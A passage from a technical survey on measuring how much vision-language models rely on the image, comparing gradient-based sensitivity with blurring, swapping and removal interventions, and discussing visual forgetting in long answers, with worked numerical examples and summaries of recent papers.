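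The 0.05 cutoff is generous, since a model can go from 90% to 78% sure of "yes" and still fall just below it. More importantly, blurring the whole picture had a much larger effect than blurring only the region. On 200 examples with Qwen3-VL-8B, the median index was 0.09 nats for the region and 2.78 nats for the whole picture, and the proportion below 0.05 fell from 41.5% to 6%. So the model responded to the picture in nearly every example. A low score for the region means only that this region made little difference, perhaps because the rest of the scene gave the answer away or because the detector marked the wrong place. When the detector finds no suitable region, the software blurs the whole picture instead. That probably happens often on POPE, which asks about many absent objects, and may partly explain why POPE usually had the lowest proportion of insensitive examples.

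Zhang also trained probes on each model's visual encoder to tell blurred pictures from intact ones. On 83 examples with a low index, the probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, but the models' top answer changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of 66 to 71 points between what the encoder represents and what the language model uses. With equal numbers of blurred and intact pictures, 50 points of that gap would appear even if the encoder held no information about blur, because a probe would score 50% by guessing while a model that never changes its answer would score 0%. A probe can also detect blur that leaves the evidence usable, and a model that still recognises a blurred spoon ought to keep its answer.

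The relationship between the index and mistakes varies by benchmark and model. On POPE, Qwen3-VL got 10.5% of the questions wrong in the fifth of examples with the lowest index and none wrong in the fifth with the highest. On MMVP the relationship reversed, with 15% wrong in the lowest fifth and 25% in the highest. The model's own confidence was the best predictor of errors in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. The index did best on the maths and science questions in the MMStar benchmark, where a random wrong answer by Qwen2.5-VL-32B had a lower index than a random right one about 86% of the time. Those results rest on only 34 and 46 questions, and LLaVA-1.5 showed the opposite pattern in maths.

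Examples with a low index in one model tended to have a low index in other models, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. Models therefore need to be compared on the same pictures and questions, and this probably applies to gradients as well.

### Measuring whether the image helps

*Visual Information Gain* (VIG) uses the correct answer, so it can separate help from harm. Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, define it as the loss with a blurred image minus the loss with the intact one. For a reference answer of $T$ tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$,

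$$\mathrm{VIG} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\Big[\log p(a_j \mid a_{<j}, q, x) - \log p(a_j \mid a_{<j}, q, x_{\text{blur}})\Big],$$

where $a_{<j}$ stands for the tokens before $a_j$.

In one example, the question is what lies on the floor near a red towel, and the reference answer is a white cat sitting next to its bowl. With a matching photograph, the gain is 0.923, which means that the image makes each token about 2.5 times as probable on (geometric) average. With a cat that isn't white, the gain is 0.409, and with a dog it is −0.520. The dog picture makes the reference answer less probable, but a KL divergence would still count this change in the output as reliance. Squared gradients could not distinguish the flat's condition from the camera's exposure in the flat-price regression, but a measure like VIG would give them opposite signs.

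The gain varies widely between words. In LLaVA-1.5's training data, "black" had a gain of 6.08 and "flying" 5.73, while "of" had 0.01 and a hyphen had −1.10. This agrees with the gradient studies by Tanti and by Wang and colleagues, in which nouns depended more on the image than punctuation and word endings did. But Lee and Hwang also find high gains for verbs, while Tanti's gradients peaked at nouns. The models are very different, so this discrepancy need not come from the method.

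Across benchmarks, the gain was mostly positive for image captions, centred near zero for POPE and mostly negative for GQA and ScienceQA, two other question-answering datasets. Lee and Hwang take this as a sign of how much each benchmark depends on vision. I'd be wary

 of that reading for POPE, because nobody can tell whether a photograph contains a spoon without looking at it. Lee and Hwang measured LLaVA-1.5 after it had learned to caption images but before it had learned to follow instructions. The value near zero may simply show that this half-trained model could not yet use a picture to answer yes-or-no questions. VIG describes a model together with its data, not the data alone.

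*Not All Tokens See Equally* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole next-token distribution with and without the image at each step of an answer. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the divergence was small for most tokens in solutions to visual maths problems and large for a few, especially numbers and geometric terms. In captions, it was higher on average for objects in the picture than for hallucinated ones. This comparison is more direct evidence of language bias than a large text gradient, because it shows what the model would have written without the picture.

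### Swapping images between examples

An older measure, the *perceptual score*, swaps images instead of blurring them. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, give each question an image from a randomly chosen example and record how much accuracy falls:

$$P_m = \frac{1}{Z}\Big(\text{accuracy} - \text{accuracy with modality } m \text{ swapped}\Big).$$

$Z$ can be either the room for improvement over always giving the most common answer, which helps in comparing tasks, or the model's own accuracy, which helps in comparing models on one task. If a model's accuracy is 60% normally and 45% with swapped images, and always giving the most common answer would be right 25% of the time, the score is 0.15/0.75 = 0.20 with the first choice and 0.15/0.60 = 0.25 with the second.

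Gat and colleagues found that newer, more accurate models for visual question answering and dialogue tended to depend less on the image than older ones did. All of these models predate today's vision-language models, so the trend is mainly of historical interest. But one of them was trained with the functional Fisher information penalty, which makes it directly relevant to squared gradients. The penalty had improved results on VQA-CP mostly for questions with numerical answers, yet none of the newer VQA-CP models had a high image score on those questions.

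The penalty therefore seems to have raised accuracy on these questions without making the model depend much on the picture. Gat and colleagues attribute the bias on this dataset to models shifting their answer frequencies towards those of the test set, which fits Shrestha and colleagues' explanation of similar methods.

Accuracy is a coarse measure of a swap's effect. A swap that lowers the probability of the right answer from 99% to 60% doesn't change accuracy, and neither does one that replaces one wrong answer with another. The new image can also support the same answer as the original, which is common when the only answers are "yes" and "no".

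### When a gradient and an intervention must agree

Let $f$ be an output such as $\log p$, and let $\delta$ be the change to the image. Taylor's theorem gives

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) = \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta + R, \qquad |R| \le \tfrac{L}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2,$$

where $L$ is the largest curvature of $f$ between the two inputs. If the change is small enough, $R$ is negligible and the gradient predicts the effect. In the logistic model with an image weight of 6, the slope of $\log p(\text{yes})$ at $v = 0$ is 3 and $L$ is 9. For a step of 0.01, the gradient predicts a change of 0.03 nats, with an error of at most 0.00045. For a step of 1, the prediction is 3 nats and the possible error is 4.5, so the formula guarantees nothing useful.

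The gradient and the intervention must also concern the same change to the input. For a faint blur, VIG is approximately $\nabla \log p \cdot (x - x_{\text{blur}})$ and VSI is approximately $\tfrac12 \delta^\top F \delta$, where $F$ is the input Fisher information. Both depend on the direction in which blurring moves the image, whereas $S_m$ weights all directions equally. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, overall brightness and fine texture, with squared gradients of 1 and 99. $S_m$ is then 100, or 50 per number. For a small change in brightness, the squared change in the output is 50 times smaller than that average suggests, and for a small change in texture it is about twice as large. Multiplying by the covariance of the actual changes, as in the linear regression, corrects for this.

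For a model with a constant slope and constant noise, the two measurements agree however far the input is moved. In deep networks, curvature, unrealistic inputs and interactions between modalities can make them disagree.

**Curvature.** Saturation makes the gradient too small, but curvature can make it too large. Suppose a model's score is $3v^2$, where $v$ is the signed contrast between an object and its background, so the score is the same whichever is lighter. At $v = 1$ the slope is 6, but replacing the photograph with its negative, which changes $v$ to $-1$, leaves the score at 3.

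Interventions can saturate too. If removing the photograph lowers the score from 12 to 6, half of the evidence is lost, but the probability of "yes" falls only from 0.999994 to 0.9975. The KL divergence is about 0.002 nats, far below Zhang's cutoff.

Gradients and interventions both involve unrealistic inputs. A gradient covers every direction in pixel space, including noise patterns that no camera would produce. A photograph with one blurred patch is unusual, and a completely blurred one is more so. Some of the 2.78 nats that Zhang measured for whole pictures could be a reaction to the blur itself, for instance if the model began its answer by remarking on the image quality. Swapping uses real photographs but creates pairs that make no sense, such as a question about a banana and a picture of a motorway. Gat and colleagues acknowledge that removing a modality from a trained model is difficult,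 and they chose swapping partly because it has no settings to tune.

When inputs are duplicated, a test that changes only one copy creates a combination that doesn't occur in the real data, so its result may never matter in use. Haufe and colleagues point out that gradients and permutation tests both assign importance to suppressors, so suppressors don't settle the choice between the two methods either.

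**Interactions between modalities.** Either modality is enough for the earlier classifier, whose score is $6v + 6t$, while a model with a score of $4vt$ needs both. At $v = t = 1$, the image's sensitivity share is 50% in each model. But setting $v$ to zero raises the loss by only 0.0025 nats in the first model and by 0.675 nats in the second.

The result also depends on what happens to the other modality. If the question is blank ($t = 0$), changing the image in the second model has no effect, and the image gradient is also zero. Gradients computed with the real question would therefore disagree with interventions tested with a blank one, because only the gradients would show a strong response to the image. The loss increases from removing each modality separately add up to 1.35 nats, but removing both raises the loss by only 0.675, so these effects can't serve as shares of a whole.

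Other methods measure different things. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MM-SHAP as adding up credit for individual words and image patches to find what proportion of a prediction each modality accounts for. The paper's own method, counterfactual modality attribution, identifies which edits to the image and text would change the predicted class, and measures how much of the change comes from the image, the text and their interaction. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (Amit, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) applies partial information decomposition to internal vectors to measure how much information about the output is unique to one modality, shared by both, or available only from the two together.

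### Multiplying the gradient by the actual change

A compromise is to keep the gradient but multiply it by the change that really occurs. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* does this for pairs of prompts with the same meaning. If $h_0$ and $h_1$ are a model's hidden vectors for the two prompts, then to first order

$$\big|\log p(y \mid h_1) - \log p(y \mid h_0)\big| \le \lVert \nabla_h \log p(y \mid h_0)\rVert \; \lVert h_1 - h_0\rVert.$$

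The experiments combined 12 prompt templates with 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets, and used eleven language models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gradient was smaller in the later layers than in the early ones. The distance between the two vectors grew from almost zero to about 70 in the later layers, and the bound grew with it. Because real changes of wording are much larger in the later layers, the smaller gradients there do not by themselves show that those layers are less sensitive. Even prompts that mean the same thing to a reader can be too far apart for a formula that assumes small changes.

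The large bound doesn't show that the outputs differ greatly. The difference in log-probability between two prompts is the same whichever layer the calculation starts from, so the bound's growth across layers can't reflect a growing difference. Multiplying the lengths also assumes that the vector moves exactly along the gradient, but in 3,000 dimensions a random change has a component of only about 2% of its length in that direction. The formula also drops the remainder $R$, so it isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound at a distance of 70. The paper lists the first-order approximation as a limitation. A more direct test would compare the measured difference with $\nabla_h \log p \cdot (h_1 - h_0)$, which accounts for the angle between the gradient and the change.

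There is some evidence that the bound tracks real behaviour. Within each model family, a larger average bound went with a higher PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of how much a model's output varies between templates. But each family contained only two or three models. Forcing the two hidden vectors to be equal at a chosen layer also reduced prompt sensitivity. This is unsurprising, because it removes a difference that later layers would otherwise pass on.

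The distance between vectors doesn't measure meaning either. In Qwen1.5-4B, typing errors moved the hidden vector further than formatting slips, which moved it further than paraphrases. The paper suggests that typing errors most disrupt how the tokeniser splits words. An auditor who multiplied text gradients by typical distances would partly be measuring tokenisation.

The paper also compares templates and questions without using gradients. It pairs every template with every question and divides the variance of a next-token logit between them, much as Sobol' indices divide the variance of a simulation's output. In nine of the eleven models, the template explained more of the variance than the question did. This test uses finite changes and realistic inputs, but a template that raised every logit equally would increase the template's share of the variance without changing any probability.

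Luo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Attend, Transform, or Silence*, followed a first-order prediction with an intervention. They study how the visual tokens' vectors change as they pass through a language model. Let $H_l$ be those vectors at layer $l$, and let $h$ be the vector at the last token of the prompt, from which the model computes the first token of its answer. Their *answer-observable influence* is

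$$\mathrm{AOI}_l = \big\lVert J_l\,(H_{l+1} - H_l)\big\rVert, \qquad J_l = \frac{\partial h}{\partial H_{l+1}}.$$

Unlike $S_m$, this calculation differentiates a hidden vector rather than a log-probability, multiplies by the actual update, and doesn't square the result. A change in $h$ may not alter the answer, so even a large value would not prove reliance.

In LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, the updates to the visual vectors remained large or even grew in the late layers, while their influence on $h$ fell. Part of that fall follows from the design, because visual vectors can affect the answer only through the layers that remain, and after the last layer they can't affect it at all. The size of an update isn't limited in this way, so size alone is a poor guide to influence.

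If the late updates have little influence, skipping them should do little harm. Luo and colleagues froze the visual vectors after layer 24 and let the text tokens keep attending to them. The table gives the scores on four benchmarks.

| Model | Visual vectors | GQA | POPE | TextVQA | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | updated as usual | 61.9 | 85.9 | 58.2 | 69.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | frozen after layer 24 | 61.1 | 86.4 | 57.2 | 69.6 |
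| Qwen3-VL | updated as usual | 61.6 | 89.1 | 80.0 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | frozen after layer 24 | 61.3 | 88.9 | 80.1 | 94.4 |

No score fell by more than one point, so the prediction held. The models may still have used the image in the late layers, because the text tokens could draw on the frozen vectors. The test also covered only layers with low predicted influence. Freezing layers with high predicted influence would show whether the measure can identify updates that matter, and comparing output distributions would reveal changes that cancel out in the average score.

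Luo and colleagues used the derivative to find a pattern across layers, but they chose which computations a faster model could skip by intervening on the model. They removed each layer's attention or feed-forward step for the visual tokens and measured the KL divergence in the output. The resulting policy cut Qwen3-VL's computation by about a third and kept 99.5% of its average performance. For Qwen2.5-VL, a 45% cut kept 95.0%.

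### Randomised networks and impossibility theorems

Before comparing gradients with interventions, one can check whether the gradients depend on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, did this for *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels to which a method gives the most importance. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. If a map stays the same after all the learned weights have been replaced, it can't explain what the network learned.

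Plain gradient maps changed substantially, so they passed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, hardly changed. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. The plain gradients again differed clearly from those of a normally trained network.

Squaring a gradient removes its sign, which can hide the effect of randomising a model's weights when the gradient is also multiplied by the input. As Adebayo and colleagues randomised more of a network's weights, the signed maps from integrated gradients soon lost all correlation with the originals. But when they ignored the signs, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, because the outline came from the input. A modality share that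 multiplies each gradient by the norm of its token could have the same problem, because visual tokens with large norms would raise the image's share even in an untrained network. Computing the share again with random weights would show how much of it comes from training.

Passing these tests is a minimal requirement. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome of the weight-randomisation test depends on the data. It uses pictures containing two objects, only one of which determines the label. On these tasks, plain and guided backpropagation both passed and highlighted the object that mattered. This is encouraging for gradients because the correct answer was known, but it concerns where the evidence is within a picture, not the balance between a picture and a text. The tests also do not rule out manipulation, because a developer can make a model's gradients misleading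 without changing its predictions.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves a limit on attribution methods that are both linear and complete, in the sense used earlier for integrated gradients. A method is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. For moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The result is easy to overstate because it covers only methods with both properties.

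Integrated gradients can't show whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output. Suppose two models with a single input $x$ both output 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, but one rises steadily while the other climbs to 1.5 and is falling at $x = 1$. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign the input exactly 1 in both models. The plain gradient at $x = 1$ is positive in the first model and negative in the second.

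Plain gradients are linear but not complete, and squared gradients are neither, so the theorems don't cover plain gradients or $S_m$. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that plain gradients give the right answer when the change is small enough, but squaring them discards the sign, which gives the direction of the effect. The impossibility result of Caraker and colleagues does apply to gradients, because it isn't restricted to complete and linear methods.

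A method that the theorems don't cover can still fail. In Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments on image data, all the methods they compared performed close to chance. The positive result for gradients holds only for sufficiently small changes, and a change large enough to matter to a user may well be too large for the result to apply.

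## Long answers: when the image acts through text already written

A language model uses its own earlier words to predict the next one. If it has written "the car is red" and then has to answer whether the car is red, it can take the answer from its own sentence. The image gradient at the answer holds that sentence fixed, so it can be close to zero even though the image determined which colour the model wrote.

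The image can therefore influence an answer in two ways. Its *direct* influence is its effect on the answer when the text written so far stays the same. Its *text-mediated* influence is its effect on the answer through changes to that text. The gradient of a late token's log-probability captures only the direct influence.

### A two-step example

Suppose the picture is a single number $v$. The model first writes "red" with probability $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$ and "blue" otherwise. It then answers "yes" with probability 0.9 after "red" and 0.1 after "blue", regardless of $v$. At $v = 0$ the two colours are equally likely.

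With the colour word fixed, the probability of "yes" doesn't depend on $v$, so the answer's sensitivity is 0.

The probability of "yes", averaged over the two possible texts, is $0.1 + 0.8\,\sigma(v)$. At $v = 0$ this equals 0.5 and has a slope of $0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.2$. The sensitivity of a yes-or-no output is the squared slope of its probability $p$ divided by $p(1-p)$, so here it is $0.04/0.25 = 0.16$.

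The sensitivity of the whole sequence is the sum of the tokens' expected sensitivities, which are $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ for the colour word and 0 for the answer.

| Output | Sensitivity | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, text fixed | 0 | How much would the answer respond if the picture changed after the model wrote the colour? |
| Answer, averaged over texts | 0.16 | How much would the answer respond if the picture changed before the model wrote anything? |
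| Whole sequence | 0.25 | How much would everything the model writes respond, including the colour? |

An auditor usually wants the second number. The third can be too high because it includes the sensitivity of text that does not affect the answer. If the model answered at random after either colour, the whole sequence would still have a sensitivity of 0.25, but the answer's sensitivity would be zero.

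A large change in the picture shows the same contrast. Replacing a picture with $v = 3$ by one with $v = -3$ lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.86 to 0.14 if the model starts its answer again. If the model has already written "red", the probability of "yes" stays at 0.9.

### Why the average needs many texts

The probability of an answer $a$ is a sum over every text $s$ that the model could write before it. Differentiating the logarithm of that sum gives

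$$\nabla_v \log P(a \mid v) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid a, v}\big[\nabla_v \log p(s, a \mid v)\big],$$

an average over the texts that lead to $a$, weighted by how often they do. In the example, 90% of the "yes" answers follow "red", which has a gradient of 0.5, and 10% follow "blue", which has a gradient of −0.5. The average is 0.4, and its square is 0.16. Squaring each text's gradient first would give 0.25, the value for the whole sequence. So for a given picture and answer, we have to average over texts before squaring, although across different pictures we square before averaging.

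A single sampled text therefore gives the wrong number, even if we compute its gradient exactly. With $n$ independent texts that lead to the same answer, the squared average is too high by $0.09/n$ on average. For nine texts, that excess is 0.01, and the result is about 0.17. Multiplying the averages from two separate batches of texts, instead of squaring one average, removes this bias.

The model also has to sample its words. If it always picks the top-ranked word, the colour jumps from "blue" to "red" at $v = 0$ and is constant everywhere else, so the gradient is zero on both sides of the jump even though the picture completely determines the text.

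*Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tries to train models to keep using the image. This requires measuring how much the image influences everything the model writes after a given step. An exact calculation would require generating new continuations and averaging over possible images, so the paper instead compares next-token distributions with and without the image over a short stretch of text already written. *Thought Branches* (2025) likewise argues that interpreting the reasoning of text-only models requires resampling it.

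### Visual forgetting

Many researchers have found that the image's measured influence fades as an answer gets longer, which they call *visual forgetting*. Some of the evidence comes from gradients: Tanti's caption generators had smaller image gradients towards the end of a caption. *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) differentiated an answer with respect to the input embeddings and found little weight on the image where the model wrote a false "12". The paper suggests penalising such departures from the image, and GACD's early stopping rule similarly ends an answer when the image share is low. But the 2023 evidence is a single example, and a correct number might have had an equally small image gradient if earlier text already implied it.

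Most of the evidence comes from attention weights, which determine how much each new token draws on every earlier position. *IKOD* (2025) found that attention to the image fell by 26% to 80% between the first and last parts of the answer in eight models. *Remember-R1* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller declines in correct answers than in incorrect ones. This doesn't show that the decline causes mistakes, since hard questions may lead to both. *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) describes models that find the relevant part of the image but don't keep attending to it.

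Some decline is expected because attention weights sum to one. As *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) points out, the share for a fixed set of image tokens therefore tends to shrink as the text grows. If a model spread its attention evenly over 500 image tokens and 100 question tokens, the image would get 83%. After the model had written 400 more tokens, the image would get 50%. This dilution probably isn't the main cause, though, because it should be worst in models with few image tokens, and *IKOD* found the smallest decline in InstructBLIP, which has only 32.

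Longer answers also contain more text that depends little on the image. *VIG* (2026), which presents a method for shortening a model's reasoning, measured how much the image helped to predict each token in about 1,700 answers to visual maths problems. The average gain per token was lower in longer answers (a correlation of −0.57), because much of the extra text consisted of restatements, self-checks and routine algebra, which a model can do from equations it has already written down.

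### Removing the image partway through

Removal experiments test whether a model still needs the image after it has started reasoning. In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) had QVQ-72B reason about problems from the MathVista benchmark. They cut each chain of reasoning at one of eight points, removed the image and had the model finish from the question and its own text. They also cleared the model's stored internal vectors, so that the image could affect the rest of the answer only through the text already written.

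Sun and colleagues measured 43.1% accuracy with the image present throughout and 40.9% when they removed it halfway through the answer. Removing it early lowered accuracy by about 20%. They conclude that in the second half of the answer, the model relies too heavily on the text it has already written.

However, they had first excluded the 30.9% of questions that the model could answer without the picture. Apart from some lucky guesses, the 40.9% must therefore reflect information from the picture that the model had put into words, possibly including the answer itself. This is strong evidence that the picture influenced the answers through the text, and only weak evidence of forgetting.

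In *Look Again, Think Slowly*, Jian, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed the image at successive steps of the answer while keeping the text already written. At each step they compared the next-token predictions with and without the image using the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. This distance fell sharply as the answer grew, and attention to the image fell to 20–30% of its initial level after about 300 tokens. They see both declines as a failure to check the reasoning against the image. But their removal test holds the text fixed, as the gradient does, so in the two-step example it would give a distance of zero at the answer.

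They also trained a model to keep attending to the image by rewarding correct answers in which attention to it stayed high in the second half. For the 7-billion-parameter version, this reward added 0.8 to 1.8 points of accuracy across five benchmarks. Continued attention to the image may therefore help a little, although most of the model's improvement came from new training examples.

The largest removal test is by Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*. They removed all visual tokens after 50, 100, 200 or 300 generated tokens in eight models with 2 to 38 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy for some of these tests.

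| Model and benchmark | Image kept | Removed after 50 | After 100 | After 200 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, WeMath (maths) | 72.3% | 64.6% | 69.9% | 71.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, LogicVista (logic) | 50.9% | 34.4% | 42.9% | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, LogicVista | 51.6% | 27.9% | 35.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, HallusionBench | 73.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% | 73.9% | 73.8% |

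Sammani and Deligiannis conclude that models rarely need the image after about 200 tokens. They therefore interpret low reliance on the image late in an answer as redundancy, whereas Sun and colleagues interpret it as forgetting. The larger Qwen model is an exception on LogicVista, where removing the image after 300 tokens still lowered its score by four points.

The late removals are a weaker test than they seem because many answers had already ended. On HallusionBench, the 300-token removal affected almost none of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers. The 50-token removal affected many more, but no model lost more than two points on that benchmark. Sammani and Deligiannis also kept the stored vectors of the text tokens, which were computed while the image was still available. Those vectors can hold visual details that aren't in the text, so this experiment can't show that the words alone were enough.

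### Separating the image, the question and the written text

In *Who Drives the Probability Game of VLMs?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) score the roles of the image, the question and the text already written at each step of an answer. They keep the answer fixed, change what the model receives, and recompute the probabilities of the same tokens, without using gradients or attention. In their causal diagram, the image affects the question (because people write questions about a given picture), and the image, the question and the earlier text all affect the next token.

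The score for the image after $j$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{VCD}_j = \log_2 \frac{p(a_1 \dots a_j \mid \text{image, no question})}{p(a_1 \dots a_j \mid \text{no image, no question})}.$$

The question's score has the same denominator. Its numerator uses the real question and averages the probability over other images, which removes the effect of the particular image. The score for the written text averages over other images and questions together, but only for the latest token, given the tokens before it.

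For 500 answers by Qwen3-VL-8B, a mild blur lowered the image score by 12.8 bits on average and a strong blur by 23.2. Replacing the picture with another of a similar subject lowered it by about 26 bits. When Xiao and colleagues changed an answer suggested in the question, the question score of the original response fell by 7.7 bits, while changing an unrelated word had almost no effect.

Over the course of an answer, the score for the text already written rose most, and the image score levelled off. The rise is partly an artefact, because the numerator of that score is the probability of one token, while the denominator is the probability of the whole answer so far, which keeps shrinking. If every token had a probability of one half under all conditions, the earlier text would have no influence, yet its score would reach 9 bits by the tenth token. The image and question scores would stay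 at zero.

The levelling-off doesn't show that the image stops mattering either, because influence through text already written would produce the same plateau. Suppose the two-step model at $v = 3$ writes each colour half the time without a picture. The image score is then 0.93 bits after "red" and still 0.93 bits after "yes", because the answer depends only on the colour word.

### Tracing influence back through the text

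Another approach follows the image's influence through the intermediate words. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, start with a matrix $W$ whose entries estimate how much each token contributes directly to each later one. They compute these from attention weights and the vectors that attention passes on, without using gradients. The contribution of every route from one token to another, with any number of steps, is then

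$$R = \gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \gamma^3 W^3 + \cdots = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of longer routes and $W$ is scaled so that its largest entry is about 1. If the image contributes 0.5 to "red", "red" contributes 0.8 to "yes" and $\gamma = 1$, the image gets 0.4 for "yes" even with no direct contribution.

In one of their examples, the decisive evidence is an officer's cap. The image patch showing it ranks 164th of 176 by direct contribution, 51st by its strongest single route, and 2nd when all routes are counted. *Tokengeist* (2026) found a similar benefit in conversations between users and text-based AI agents. On one set of conversations, tracing influence back through the intermediate turns recovered 87% of the original sources, up from 18% without it.

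The entries of $W$ are never negative, so routes that push the answer in opposite directions add up when they should cancel. Yuan and colleagues tested their rankings by deleting the top-ranked inputs and measuring how much the probability of the original response fell. Their method did better than seven others, but the test scores the whole response with its earlier words in place, so it corresponds to the 0.25 in the two-step example, not the 0.16.

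In *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026) divide the logit of each word in a video caption among the video, the audio, the prompt and the caption so far. They credit the position from which the model reads information, even if the information originally came from somewhere else. Information about a sound that the model has already described can therefore count as a contribution from text.

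When Cascone and colleagues blacked out the video or silenced the audio but kept the caption written so far, the caption's contribution rose in all nine models. For words naming the source of a sound in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, blacking out the video cut the video's contribution by 7.0 logit units, but the logit fell by only 3.3. The audio offset 3.2 units of the loss and the earlier text 1.4. Removing an input while keeping the text can therefore understate how much the model was using that input. They also tried multiplying logit gradients by the inputs in three of the models. The sign of the result predicted whether removing the video or audio would raise or lower the logit about as well as chance, or worse.

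### Neglected or already used

A falling image gradient could mean that the model neglects the picture as it writes, or that it has already written down what it needs from the picture. Removing the image late can't distinguish these cases because it would affect neither kind of model. Making the same swap to a different picture at two different times can distinguish them. The early swap happens before the model writes anything, and the model then generates new texts and answers. The late swap happens after the text is written, and the model then finishes. If only the early swap changes the answer, the picture acted through the text, but if neither swap does, the model ignored the difference between the two pictures.

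Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, come close to this design. They made 800 pairs of similar pictures for which the same question has different answers. They had a model reason about one picture, then swapped in the other and added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to its reasoning. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when it started with the second picture, but only 34.1% after a late swap. It tended to give the answer that fitted the first picture, so its answer depended on that picture through the text it had already written about it.

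The model could still use the new picture, since accuracy rose to 85.4% when the user sent a separate message asking it to look again. So even if the gradient is small at one point in an answer, a new instruction can restore the image's influence later.

For text models, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adds a hint to a question and estimates how much of the hint's effect on the answer is direct and how much runs through the written reasoning. The direct effect was larger for one model on two sets of questions, and the effect through the reasoning was larger for another model on two sets. The same method could work for images. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) tested how written text affects the answer in a multimodal model, and found that rewriting the model's description of an imagined scene strongly changed its answer.

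Relying on the text is efficient when the text is right, but it leaves mistakes uncorrected. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) inserted one false statement about the picture at the start of a model's reasoning, before the model had written anything about the picture itself. On questions about everyday scenes that ten models could answer unaided, the models recovered from the false statement only 50% of the time on average, ranging from 16% to 84%. With a neutral sentence in the same place, they were right 94% of the time. When a written description replaced the picture, they recovered 86% of the time.

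This is better evidence of neglect than a falling gradient, although the models did use the picture to correct the statement in half the cases. Attention would not have revealed the problem, because models that accepted the false statement still attended to the object it described. Steering their attention during generation didn't help, but training them on examples of successful correction did. The relevant gradient for this kind of failure is the one taken with the text fixed, because it measures whether the picture can still change the answer after the model has written something false.
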